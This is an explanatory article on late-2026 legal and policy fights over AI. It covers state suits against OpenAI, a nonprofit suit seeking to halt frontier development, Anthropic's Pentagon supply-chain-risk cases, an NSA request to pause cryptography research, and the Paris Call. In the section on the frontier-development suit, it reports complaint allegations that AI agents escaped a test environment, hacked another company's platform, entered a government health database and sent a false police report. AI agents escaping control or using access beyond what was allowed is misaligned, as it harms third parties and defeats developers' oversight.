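The plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa separately makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and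 that it wants policies for the whole industry rather than one company.

The claims about safety statements are fairly conventional, because a judge can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew without deciding how anyone should build AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a harder request, for an order to stop OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so a judge would have to invent one or accept the company's.

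Florida made a similar request in September, asking for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company might argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary, while Florida could answer that OpenAI can end the pause at any time. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the eight newer cases are at an early stage.

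### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies developing more advanced models.

The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It names five practices:

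- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also describes agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. On future dangers, it quotes AI companies' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned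 investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Meta declined to comment on the day, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no formal reply or ruling by 13 November.

A court would first have to decide whether the nonprofits can sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time spent countering a threat to an organisation's mission can meet this requirement, but the cost of preparing a lawsuit cannot.

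The nonprofits must then show that the practices break the law. Hacking is their best example, since computer crime statutes already forbid it. But those statutes usually require a knowing or intentional act, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when an AI agent acts without instructions. No California statute bans developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits rely largely on *public nuisance* for that claim, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property. A California appeal court used nuisance law in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. Those companies had already sold the paint, but much of the harm the nonprofits allege has not happened yet.

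A judge cannot tell from a forecast of disaster what an order would achieve. Suppose the risk is 25% if everyone continues, and an order against these companies would reduce it to 23% because others would carry on. The judge would have to weigh that reduction of two percentage points against any medical or scientific advances the order delayed. If the order allowed less careful developers to take the lead, the risk might rise to 26%. Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole, so a judge could not use it to work out the risk under an order. The judge would also have to define which models are forbidden clearly enough for engineers to comply, and find someone to inspect their work.

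A legislature is the better forum for a general freeze. It can hear from people outside the lawsuit, create an inspectorate, set thresholds and change them later. California courts can also decline an Unfair Competition Law claim that would make them set complex economic policy. The US Supreme Court gave similar reasons in 2011 when it rejected a nuisance claim over power companies' greenhouse gases, but Congress had already given an agency power over those emissions. Congress has given no agency comparable power over frontier AI. Swenson reports that this may change now that Democrats have won control of Congress, and that President Trump has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves.

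Existing law applies to companies even without a specific statute. If the nonprofits prove that AI agents keep attacking other people's computers, a judge could order the companies to contain and monitor the agents. The order would address conduct the law already forbids, and a court could check whether the companies complied.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can also pressure AI companies without clear legal power to do so. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (also known as the Department of War), demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

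Any customer may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. Hegseth went further and formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the narrower statute. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

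The other case concerned a 2018 law on security in government purchasing. Anthropic lost it on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no hostile motive is necessary, because the statute concerns a company's actions and not its reasons for them. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

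The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon had excluded it without prior notice and a hearing. The judges thought the need for speed justified holding the hearing afterwards, and Anthropic had since made its case and failed. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. On the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Her concern is hard to dismiss because every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on that reading an honest contractual restriction looks much like a security threat.

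On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

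### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

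The agency has good reason to worry, since publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it could expose private messages and bank payments. Officials can also lawfully make a request, but an order under a statute is different because it specifies what the company must do and a judge can review it. Congress has authorized some orders of this kind. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but it doesn't cover research in general.

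US courts try to separate persuasion from coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a New York regulator could not use threats to make insurers cut ties with a gun rights group because of its views. The judges had to assume that the group's allegations were true. No threat has come to light in the NSA's case. But the agency belongs to the department that excluded Anthropic after a refusal earlier in the year, so a company might reasonably wonder what would happen after another refusal. If the government thinks the research is dangerous enough to stop, it should ask Congress for the power to stop it, with a time limit and court review. The court could examine secret evidence in private.

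### The Paris Call

Companies and governments can also agree on safety measures voluntarily. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

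The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The warnings could help quickly, because a company that learns how a competitor's agents escaped can check its own systems. But the Call has no deadlines or common limit on risk, and a company can justify skipping a test by saying it wasn't appropriate.

Public promises sometimes acquire legal force later. In their complaints, the eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that its image was misleading. Such a claim requires a promise specific enough to tell whether it was broken, such as "an outside laboratory will test every new model for 30 days before release", and the Paris Call contains few promises like that.

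Voluntary agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk in the United States, where antitrust law restricts deals that limit competition. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Sharing warnings about incidents is much easier to defend than jointly deciding to delay products. If the companies believe everyone should slow down, they would be safer asking for a statute that requires it. The statute would also bind companies that had not signed a voluntary agreement.
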